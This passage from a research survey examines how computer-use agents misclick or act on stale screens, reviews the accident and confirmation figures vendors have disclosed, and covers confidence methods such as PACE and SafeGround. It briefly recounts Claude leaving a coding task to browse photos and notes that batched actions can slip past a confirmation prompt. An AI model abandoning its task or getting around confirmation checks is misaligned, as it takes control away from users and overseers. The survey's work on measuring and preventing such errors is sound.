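Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that happens while the model is thinking. The agent can carry out its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep its decision and update only the detail that has changed, such as the click's position. The table shows how often each approach succeeded with Qwen3.8-27B.

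| Task | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stops | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Banner pushes a "Continue" button down | 0% | Not reported | 100% |

Chen and Wang held the timing of the model's answer and the click constant and changed only which view of the screen supplied the coordinates, so the rise from 0% to 100% on the faster balloon didn't come from a quicker response.

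Restarting after the screen changes can make matters worse. It added a delay of up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. The balloon kept moving during the restart, and at 2 pixels per second this cut the chance of success from 100% to zero. Restarting should work better on most web pages, because a banner usually moves a button only once.

Updating the position doesn't help if the decision itself is out of date. When the trading signal reverses, the agent has to choose again. It would also have to choose again if the user's limit was $500 and an invoice total rose from $450 to $520 while the agent was preparing to pay it. If the agent updated only the position of "Pay now", it would be more likely to exceed the limit.

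The perfect scores also depend on updates written for each task. Software that tracks a balloon can't find "Review details" on an unfamiliar page, and a general method might need another model call, which would add delay. Updating the balloon's position raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, from 0% to only 69%.

Chen and Wang built an agent controller called Chronotope around this idea. It monitors the screen while the model works, then keeps, updates or reconsiders the pending action. They compared it with an existing system, Agent S3, running both on Qwen3.8-27B, and Chronotope cut the median delay by 85.5%. Chronotope succeeded in every trial whether it had 8 or 16 seconds to respond, while Agent S3 succeeded in none of the 8-second trials and 88% of the 16-second ones.

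Most of that saving came from having the model write less. Agent S3 spent about half its time verifying earlier steps, analysing the screen and planning in words. This time is wasted when the target is moving, but on a payment page the same steps might catch a bad decision. The speed tests don't measure what an agent loses by skipping them.

When deadlines are very short, an agent can prepare its responses in advance. Dong and colleagues had a model write a set of conditional actions while the screen was quiet, such as which key to press for each possible prompt. When a prompt appeared, the model only had to pick the matching entry. With a 650-millisecond window, this raised success from 50% to 79%, and the agent never pressed a wrong key, partly because the software discarded any choice that came too late. The method works only when someone can list the likely responses beforehand.

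### Information that appears between screenshots

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, which mainly tests missed information, whereas ChronotopeGym mainly tests actions that go out of date. In DynamicGUIBench, something important happens between two of the agent's screenshots, and neither image fully shows it. The benchmark builds on OSWorld and has 149 tasks in ten application categories.

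The tasks cover four situations. A warning or login error may interrupt the work, or the task may depend on something the agent saw or selected a few steps earlier. The agent may also have to choose from a list that changes, such as an inbox, or respond to something that appears briefly in a video or text. In one example, a web page briefly shows an instruction to click "Refresh" after a cache error. An agent that misses it keeps clicking "Login" without success.

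With a limit of 50 steps, the best existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored only 15.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 8.7%. On OSWorld itself, they scored 25.8% and 17.2%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the changing screen alone. The models were also small or fairly old, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also built an agent, DynamicUI, that records the screen as video and selects the most relevant frames for the model. Frame selection alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 15.1% to 17.4%. The full system, which also used a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review progress and suggest what to do next, reached 22.1%. When Qwen3-VL-8B did the reviewing instead, the score fell to 11.3%, lower than with no additions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on a capable reviewer.

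DynamicGUIBench doesn't record when actions arrive, so it can't show how many failures were due to late or outdated clicks.

### Checking the screen again just before the click

A harness can catch many changes by looking at the screen again immediately before it sends a click. Xu's version takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons with the state of the screen when the model last saw it:

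- **The target area:** It compares a square of 160 × 160 pixels around the planned click. A standard measure of image similarity gives identical squares a score of 1, and the harness stops the click if the score is below 0.92.
- **The whole screen:** It stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have changed noticeably.
- **The list of windows:** It stops the click if a new window has opened with a word such as "alert", "warning" or "security" in its title.

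The check adds less than 0.1 seconds and doesn't use a model. To test it, Xu staged changes during the delay. With Claude Opus 4.6, the check stopped the action in all 180 runs where the change was visible. Both image comparisons were necessary. Only the whole-screen comparison caught a small banner in the corner of the screen, because the banner didn't change the target area. Other changes affected only the target area. Checking the list of windows caught no changes that the image comparisons had missed.

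Xu reports no false alarms in 30 runs without a staged change. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. In a separate set of 45 runs, ordinary browser animation triggered the check once. False alarms add up over a task just as misclicks do, so even at a rate of 2% per click, they would interrupt almost half of 30-click tasks.

Xu set the thresholds on a clean Linux desktop, where a ticking clock and a blinking cursor change less than 0.05% of pixels per second. A video or a rotating advertisement would easily exceed 0.2%. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing summaries of the page's structure instead of its pixels, but it does this to see whether an action worked, not to check the screen beforehand. The summary originally recorded only the length of the page's text, so it missed one tooltip replacing another of the same length. It would also have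 missed a price rising from $500 to $700.

The whole-screen comparison could miss that price change too. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, and one changed digit might alter only a few hundred. Unless the price is close to the button, the click would go ahead.

Jiang and colleagues designed a browser check that should catch such changes. While the agent plans, the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If it records any before the agent acts, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. In 14 test cases, each run ten times, the check prevented every failure, whereas warning the agent in writing to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. However, refreshed advertisements can also stop the agent, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. The check also can't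 detect operating system dialogs, because it runs inside the browser.

Neither check can stop the page from changing just before the click. In Jiang and colleagues' system, about 0.13 seconds pass between the check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. They suggest that browsers could close this gap by accepting a condition with each click, such as that the target is still the same element, and clicking only if the condition still holds.

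The harness cannot detect some changes by comparing screenshots. Xu's check missed almost every change that affected how a page would respond to a click without altering its appearance. Similarly, a login code can expire on the server while the page looks the same. A click can also be wrong when the screen hasn't changed. If the agent aimed at "Pay now" by mistake, both screenshots show "Pay now" in the same place, so catching the error requires a separate check of what the agent is about to click.

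### How often ordinary screens change

None of these studies measured how often an ordinary screen changes in a way that matters between the screenshot and the click. Xu timed the delay but staged the changes. Chen and Wang also staged theirs, as did Liu, Pan and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues showed that relevant changes occur on real websites, but they chose five sites because such changes occur there, and they did not report how often.

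The missing figure determines how serious the problem is. Suppose changes that would spoil a click occur at random, on average once every T seconds. The chance of at least one during a delay of t seconds is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

The table compares Xu's average delay with the 0.13 seconds that remain after Jiang and colleagues' check.

| Average time between relevant changes | Chance during 6.51 seconds | Chance during 0.13 seconds |
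|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.3% | 0.22% |
| 10 minutes | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 0.18% | 0.004% |

If the screen changed once every ten minutes, outdated screenshots would cause about 1 click in 90 to go wrong. That is more than half the 2% misclick rate assumed in the earlier estimate of harm. If the screen changed once an hour, they would add little to that rate.

Pages change most in the first seconds after they load, which is often when an agent takes its next screenshot. A harness can reduce the risk by waiting for the page to stop changing before taking the screenshot, although some pages never stop.

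The closest thing to a measurement is Xu's set of 30 runs without staged changes, in which nothing on the screen changed enough to trigger the check. But those runs used a quiet test desktop, not busy websites. A developer could get a better estimate by running a similar check during everyday tasks, recording every change near the target, and having a person judge which ones would have misdirected the click.

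## Accident rates reported for released agents

Researchers can learn how errors happen by staging them in tests, but not how often they happen in everyday use. Companies that release agents can count accidents on ordinary tasks, and OpenAI published one such count when it released Operator in January 2025.

### Operator's 13 errors

OpenAI gave the model behind Operator 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model ran without safeguards such as confirmation prompts. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI describes the other five as possibly severe or to some degree irreversible:

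- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of wrongly removing labels from many emails at once
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 prompts. If no prompt produced more than one error, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 21% for all errors and from about 2% to 11% for the five serious ones. OpenAI also had to guess what people would ask Operator to do, and the intervals don't account for the chance that it guessed wrong. If the measured rates held in actual use, someone who gave this model ten tasks a day would see, on average, more than one error a day and a serious one every two days.

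Some press coverage made the result sound worse. In *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer*, an article for Sherwood News, Keegan wrote that Operator made a "consequential" mistake 13% of the time. That figure includes the eight errors that were easy to reverse, although Keegan mentions later in the article that some of the mistakes were easily reversible.

OpenAI doesn't say what caused any of the 13 errors. Each of the serious ones could have been a perception error or a bad decision, as these invented explanations show:

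| Error | Possible perception error | Possible bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong recipient | The agent clicks the name next to the right one | The agent picks the wrong one of two contacts called Maria |
| Labels removed in bulk | The agent aims at one email's checkbox and hits "Select all" | The agent assumes that tidying the inbox includes removing labels |
| Wrong date for the reminder | The agent clicks the neighbouring day in a calendar | The agent miscounts "two weeks from Friday" |
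| Wrong food item | The agent misreads the name of a dish | The agent picks a substitute without asking |

We would need more detail about each run to settle this with the counterfactual test. Operator misread keys and wallet addresses in other tests, so it could plausibly have misread the recipient and the date too. But the 13% and 5% rates include unintended actions from all causes, and misclicks could account for anywhere from none to all of them.

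The count still puts a rough ceiling on Operator's miss rate. In the earlier calculation of harm from misclicks, a 2% miss rate led to 2.4 harmful misclicks per 100 tasks, which is compatible with five serious errors of all kinds. A miss rate of 12.7% led to about 15, which is above the upper end of Operator's interval. So Operator probably missed less than 12.7% of the time, unless its tasks needed fewer than 30 clicks or fewer than 5% of the elements it hit were consequential. Some of its tasks were long, since Keegan describes an OpenAI demonstration in which Operator took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz.

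### How often agents ask first

OpenAI tested how reliably Operator asks for confirmation before risky actions. It used 607 tasks in 20 categories and measured recall:

recall = times the agent asked when it should have ÷ times it should have asked

Operator's average recall was 92%, so it went ahead without asking in about one of every 12 cases where it should have asked. Recall doesn't measure needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

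OpenAI repeated the measurement for later agents. It moved Operator to a version of its o3 model in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers the agent that combined Operator's browser with research tools and a command line, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a general-purpose model that can also operate a computer.

| Agent or model | All risky actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
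|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

ChatGPT agent also asked for confirmation every time before changing who could access a file or other resource. These results are reassuring about the most dangerous actions, but the first column doesn't show a trend. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than OpenAI first reported, so the test or its scoring had probably changed. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many of the agent's confirmations as failures. GPT-5.4's score comes from a new version of the test.

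Developers who build on GPT-5.4 can also set their own rules for when it asks, so their products may ask more or less often than the model did in OpenAI's test.

### Errors that no question precedes

The recall test uses tasks that call for a risky action, so the agent has normally planned that action. An agent that clicks "Pay now" by accident has not planned a payment, so it could score 100% on financial transactions and still pay an invoice without asking.

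A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let k be the share of harmful errors in which the agent knows that it is about to take a risky action, r the recall in those cases, and c the share of errors that users notice when the agent asks. Then:

share of harmful errors prevented = k × r × c

The table compares Operator's recall with perfect recall. The values of k and c are assumptions.

| Agent knows the action is risky (k) | User notices the error (c) | Prevented at 92% recall | Prevented at 100% recall |
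|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 37% | 40% |

If half the harmful errors are misclicks the agent doesn't expect, perfect recall can prevent at most half the harm, even if users notice every error the agent asks about.

OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Keegan describes it as a 90% cut in the error rate, but a confirmation prompt only gives the user a chance to stop an error the agent has already made.

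The figure may reflect the 92% recall. In that case, k × c would have to be about 98%, meaning that the agent knows about nearly every risky action and users notice nearly every error. OpenAI may also have rerun the 13 failed prompts with confirmations switched on, though it doesn't mention doing so. If one error had remained, the reduction would have been 92%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 99% because there were so few cases.

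A 90% reduction would lower the rate of serious errors from 5% to 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5%, OpenAI would have needed about 600 prompts without a serious error, roughly as many as it used to test confirmations.

The five serious errors give the claim some support. In at least two, the model presumably intended to send an email or place an order but got a detail wrong. If it had asked for confirmation, the user would have had a chance to notice the wrong name or dish. It is less clear whether the model intended to remove labels from so many emails, or whether it would have asked first.

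One of OpenAI's other safeguards is to have the agent refuse some tasks entirely. This doesn't depend on the agent knowing what its click will do, because an agent that never opens a bank's payment page can't misclick there. In one test, Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. In a later comparison on high-stakes financial tasks, ChatGPT agent refused 89% and the o3 version of Operator refused 98%.

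The other safeguard, watch mode, pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Once ChatGPT agent enters such a site, watch mode stays on for the rest of the task. A user who is watching may see an accidental click on "Pay now", but only after it happens, so watch mode helps most when the user can still cancel the payment.

### What developers have disclosed since

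OpenAI didn't repeat the 100-prompt count when it moved Operator to o3, and its account of ChatGPT agent's mistakes gives no new count. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of OpenAI's manual tests for sharing sensitive data by mistake, but with so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%.

In 2026, OpenAI's published tests covered a wider range of accidents. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 out of 1 for avoiding accidental destruction of data, about the same as the 0.88 of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. In a harder test, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.53 for preserving a simulated user's work while undoing its own changes after a long task. These tests concern files and shared workspaces, so a low score suggests that the model confused its own work with someone else's rather than misclicking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also covers accidental data destruction and confirmations.

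OpenAI reports that on its internal safety benchmark for computer use, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark uses the hardest business scenarios, in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol produced unintended outcomes about 2.3 times as often as Fable 5.1.

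An 89% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 5.5% or from 5% to 0.55%, and the difference matters to users. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so even absolute rates wouldn't show how often Astra has accidents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes unauthorized transactions and data loss as significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has tested agents on a much larger scale. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar simulation of ordinary computer-use tasks could measure accident rates far more precisely than a test of 100 prompts.

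Anthropic is more direct about clicking errors in its documentation, warning that Claude "might make mistakes or hallucinate when outputting specific coordinates" and may be less reliable in niche applications or when using several applications at once. It tells developers to review Claude's actions and logs, and not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision. In its best practices guide, Anthropic describes large and medium-sized elements as reliable to click and small ones as difficult. It gives no error rates in either place.

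Anthropic also notes that an agent can bypass a confirmation prompt even when it clicks accurately. Claude can request several actions in one response, so a harness that asks the user to confirm only once per response may let it finish a payment before the user sees the last step. Anthropic therefore advises developers to check for consequential actions before each step.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reports that Google tested an early computer-use model on two benchmarks of web tasks, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager. Task completion scores don't measure accidents, because an agent that gives up harmlessly and one that buys the wrong ticket both count as failures.

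The table summarizes these disclosures. None of the figures in it is a rate of misclicks.

| Developer and product | Evidence or warning | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Operator | 13 errors on 100 prompts, 92% confirmation recall | What caused the errors, or how confirmations cut risk by 90% |
| OpenAI, Operator with o3 | 94% confirmation recall | Whether the agent made fewer errors |
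| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | 91.0% confirmation recall, eight passed tests on data sharing | How often it made errors on everyday tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 for avoiding data destruction, 94% confirmation recall | How often it clicked the wrong element |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in hard scenarios | How often accidents happen on ordinary tasks |
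| Anthropic, Claude | Warnings about wrong coordinates and small targets | How often either problem occurs |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Tests on two web-task benchmarks | How much harm the agent did along the way |

### What users and the press report

Users see accidents that developers may not have tested for. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected users' accounts of them in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They searched Reddit for terms such as "Operator", "Computer Use" and "mistake", read 1,850 posts and kept the 221 that described unintended consequences of agents that operate a screen. They then interviewed 14 people who had used such agents and sorted the posts and interviews into themes.

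This method can't produce an accident rate, because the researchers selected posts in which something had gone wrong, and people rarely post about tasks an agent completed correctly. Some posts also describe things people feared would happen, such as an agent deleting a whole disk, rather than things that did happen. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of errors people notice.

Many of the reported problems match the faults researchers find in tests. One interviewee said agents became less accurate as buttons got smaller. Another worked with car interfaces, where some buttons appeared for only a few seconds and the agent needed about five seconds to respond. The same person drew grid lines over an image of the interface to help the agent, but it then often got the position right along one axis and wrong along the other. Anthropic also tested coordinate grids and found no reliable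 improvement.

A few reports contain enough detail to suggest a cause. One user noticed that the agent announced a click at (637, 20) but the pointer went to (1274, 40). Both coordinates were doubled, which suggests a scaling fault in the harness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list this case among inaccurate outputs, but the model's coordinates may have been correct.

Another user asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent chose the 18th and 27th. If both dates were in the same month, they were in the same column of the calendar. The first choice was a day early and the second a day late, so clicks that were always off in the same direction wouldn't explain the error. The agent could have narrowly missed twice, misread the calendar or confused the dates while planning.

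An agent can also choose the wrong recipient for reasons unrelated to vision. One interviewee's agent had trouble finding people because the names on their profiles didn't match the names the user had given them. Operator could have misdirected its email for a similar reason.

Interviewees also complained that agents were slow and asked for confirmation too often, even on simple tasks. Some felt they might as well do the work themselves. A developer who raises recall by making an agent ask more often may lose these users.

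The best-known case in the press comes from Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024), which describes two errors that occurred while the company was recording demonstrations. In one, Claude "accidentally clicked" to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another, it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Futurism was among the outlets that repeated the story.

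Anthropic's wording suggests a misclick, but Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to click. Claude may have aimed at another button, or it may have stopped the recording deliberately without understanding what it would lose.

Both incidents also appear in the user study, in almost the same words. Two Reddit posts mention Yellowstone, and an interviewee describes the lost recording, although that interviewee's listed experience was with a different company's agent. These are probably retellings of Anthropic's story, so counting them as separate accidents would overstate the evidence.

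| Incident | Reported by | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer goes to exactly twice the announced coordinates | Reddit user | Scaling fault in the harness |
| Agent misses a button that appears for a few seconds | Interviewee | Slow response |
| Agent opens Feishu, a similar-looking application, instead of the Edge browser | Interviewee | Confusion between similar elements |
| Agent repeatedly selects the wrong spreadsheet column, often the next one | Two Reddit users | Unknown |
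| Agent chooses flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th | Reddit user | Unknown |
| Agent orders two items without telling the user | Reddit user | Unknown |
| Claude stops a screen recording and loses the footage | Anthropic | Unknown, possibly a misclick |
| Claude leaves a coding task to look at photos | Anthropic | Unknown |

The double order shows how little a reader can learn about the cause of an error from a short report. The user saw only the result, and the agent might have clicked a "+" button by mistake, submitted the order twice or misunderstood the quantity.

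Public incident records don't supply the missing accident rates. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, lists "None found" under known incidents in its entry for *ChatGPT Agent*. This is weak evidence that the agent has had no accidents, because someone who receives the wrong food order is more likely to complain to the restaurant than to notify a researcher.

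## Measuring confidence, zooming in and declining to click

OpenAI's agents ask for approval when they plan a risky action. An agent could also ask when it is unsure where to click, which might prevent some accidental clicks on "Pay now". It would need an estimate of how likely each click is to be right, but most grounding models return only a pair of coordinates.

An agent that can estimate its own reliability could also zoom in on part of the screen before clicking. If it is still unsure, it could abstain from acting and instead ask, wait or pass the decision to another system or a person.

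### Three sources of confidence

Software can estimate confidence in a click in three main ways:

- **Repeated predictions:** It runs the model several times on the same screenshot and measures how widely the clicks spread.
- **Digit probabilities:** It reads how likely the model considered each digit of the coordinates it wrote.
- **The model's own statement:** It asks the model how sure it is.

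A model is well calibrated if the clicks it scores at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but calibration can be very poor. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested the model MAI-UI-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model gave the pieces of text in its answers an average probability of 94%, but it hit only 49% of the targets.

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it ranks correct clicks above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct click scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

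### Why an uncertain hundreds digit matters more

Many models place clicks on a grid with 1,000 steps in each direction and write each coordinate as three digits. In a browser window 1,440 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit of the horizontal coordinate by one moves the click 144 pixels, while changing the units digit by one moves it less than 1.5 pixels.

Suppose "Review details" and "Pay now" are side by side, each 120 pixels wide, with a gap of 24 pixels. The middle of "Review details" is 84 pixels from the near edge of "Pay now", so changing the hundreds digit of the x-coordinate by one can move a click from the middle of "Review details" onto "Pay now". Changing the units digit by as much as nine would leave the click on "Review details".

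Li and colleagues' method, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), published in September 2026, therefore gives the hundreds digit the most weight. It first calculates an entropy, H, for each digit from the probabilities of the values the model could have written. H is 0 if the model is certain and about 2.3 if all ten values are equally likely. The score for one coordinate is:

uncertainty = (100 × H(hundreds) + 10 × H(tens) + H(units)) ÷ 111

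Li and colleagues illustrate this with two clicks in Stata, a statistics program. The tens-digit values in the table follow from the scores they report.

| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy of the tens digit | about 1.75 | about 0.45 |
| Entropy of the units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Average with equal weights | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| PACE | 0.35 | 1.90 |

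The model spread its probability across nearby positions for the correct click, and across five positions 100 steps apart for the wrong one. An equally weighted average makes the correct click look less certain than the wrong one, but PACE ranks the two correctly. When asked directly how confident it was, the model gave both clicks a 98% chance of being right.

The next table compares AUROC for three models on ScreenSpot-Pro.

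| Source of confidence | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |
| Digit entropies with equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Spread of ten repeated clicks | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Model's own rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |

The models' own ratings were worse than guessing. Most of PACE's advantage over the other methods comes from using the coordinate digits, and the weights add a little more. PACE also needs only the computation that produces the click, while repeating the click ten times takes about ten times as much.

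The lower digits still matter for small errors. When a wrong click was less than 50 pixels off, weighting all digits equally worked better than PACE for two of the three models. PACE could also overstate the uncertainty near a round number, because 498 and 502 start with different digits but are only four apart.

Declining the least certain clicks can prevent many errors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, EvoCUA-8B avoided 78.6% of its wrong clicks by declining half of its clicks, but 19% of the clicks it made were still wrong. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, declining 10% of clicks avoided 36.7% of the wrong ones.

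PACE works only if the developer can read the digit probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. It also needs a fixed coordinate scale and a model that writes each digit separately.

### SafeGround, step by step

A ranking doesn't tell a developer where to draw the line between clicking and declining. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, published in February, propose a way to set that line using only the model's clicks. It has five steps:

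1. **Sample:** The model locates the target ten times on the same screenshot, with a setting that adds randomness to its answers.
2. **Group:** SafeGround divides the screen into small squares and counts the clicks in each. It ignores squares with no more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest one, then joins neighbouring squares into regions.
3. **Score:** It calculates how widely the clicks spread across the regions.
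4. **Set a threshold:** It uses test cases with known answers to find the highest uncertainty score it can accept without exceeding a chosen error rate.
5. **Act or pass on:** The agent makes clicks at or below the threshold. It declines the rest or passes them to a stronger model.

If p is each region's share of the total density of clicks, the uncertainty score for two or more regions is:

0.6 × (1 − Σp²) + 0.2 × E + 0.2 × (density of the runner-up ÷ density of the leader)

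E is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that an even split gives 1. Suppose the model aims for "Review details" but sometimes hits "Pay now", and all its clicks on a given button fall in the same small square. The formula gives these scores:

| Clicks on "Review details" | Clicks on "Pay now" | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

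The jump between two and three clicks on "Pay now" comes from the 30% rule, which makes SafeGround ignore two stray clicks. Ignoring them may be sensible when they land on something harmless, but a model that clicks "Pay now" in two of ten attempts isn't safe to use on this page.

To set the threshold, SafeGround counts how many test clicks it would accept at each possible value and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates a 95% upper bound on the true error rate, using a standard method called Clopper–Pearson. Suppose the user wants at most 10% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and the test cases give these invented results:

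| Threshold | Accepted clicks | Wrong clicks | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 11.4% |

SafeGround would set the threshold at 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the observed error rate is below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The agent would make a click that scored 0.04 and decline one that scored 0.51.

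The 95% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The bound is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance, but SafeGround tries many and keeps the highest that passes, which makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Still, when Wang, Fan and Wang repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the chosen limit.

They also passed uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, which hit 53.3% of the targets when it handled every case. The table shows the combined system's accuracy for four of the six models they tested.

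| Smaller model | Accuracy alone | With SafeGround, 34% error limit | With SafeGround, 50% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% | 52.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | Not achievable | 50.0% |

With Holo1.5-7B, the combination beat both models, presumably because they fail on different cases. But a 34% limit allows about a third of accepted clicks to be wrong, which would be unacceptable for payments. The limit also doesn't cover Gemini's clicks, and 41% of the best combined system's clicks still missed.

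### Which estimate works best

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., June 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, using four models and four sets of test screens. The models' weights are published, which let researchers inspect their internal calculations.

Methods that read these internal calculations had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations. One of them, SAPLMA, trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.889 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The benchmark that compared the methods predates PACE, and its main comparison leaves out SafeGround's score because five samples per click were too few to measure the spread reliably.

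Outsiders can't inspect the internal calculations of commercial models, so Kumar and colleagues could test only eight methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hybrid method called CCP did best in six of the 12 combinations, and the model's own stated confidence did best in the rest.

Gemini's stated confidence scored 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2, very different from the ratings in Li and colleagues' test. However, Gemini hit only 44.7% of the ScreenSpot-v2 targets, while all four open models hit at least 87%. Some of Gemini's misses may therefore come from errors in how the test handled coordinates, and such misses could be unusually easy to detect. On another set of screens, UI-Vision, Gemini's best self-rating scored only 0.740.

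A developer can't safely choose a method from someone else's results. For a given open model, methods often ranked similarly across different test screens, with correlations as high as 0.97. But the average correlation between an open model's rankings and those of the commercial models was 0.08, too close to zero to show any relationship.

Kumar and colleagues also tried drawing a circle around each click, sized to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the circles for the open models had radii of 833 to 1,547 pixels. A circle that size covers much of a screen, so it does little to narrow down which button the model might hit.

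### Zooming in and checking the result

Instead of declining an uncertain click, an agent can enlarge part of the screenshot and try again. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, published in October, adjust the enlargement to the target's size and have the model check its own answer. They tested this with two versions of Qwen3-VL, which reads images in squares of 32 × 32 pixels. Accuracy rises steeply until the target is about three squares, or 96 pixels, across, so AdaGround uses this formula:

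magnification = 96 ÷ shorter side of the target in pixels, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 4

AdaGround first shows the model the whole 3840 × 2160 screen at about half size, so the 16-pixel checkbox is 8 pixels wide. The model gives the checkbox's position and estimates its size. If the size estimate is right, the formula gives a zoom factor of 6, but AdaGround caps it at 4, so the checkbox becomes 64 pixels wide. The enlarged view covers 256 × 256 pixels of the original screen.

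AdaGround also makes a separate attempt with a wider view of 1288 × 728 pixels, enlarged to twice its size. If the two attempts disagree by more than 14 pixels, it draws a red circle at each position in turn and asks the model whether the circle is on the right element. It keeps the position with the higher probability of "Yes". If that probability is below 99%, it crosses out the position and has the model look again.

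The table gives accuracy and average time per click for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. "Simple zoom" means using only the wider view.

| Test set | One look | Simple zoom | AdaGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 51.3%, 4.7 seconds | 63.5%, 7.3 seconds | 66.2%, 24.9 seconds |
| OSWorld-G | 64.7%, 0.9 seconds | 70.7%, 3.1 seconds | 76.1%, 13.3 seconds |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.1%, 1.8 seconds | 91.9%, 4.2 seconds | 91.9%, 14.9 seconds |

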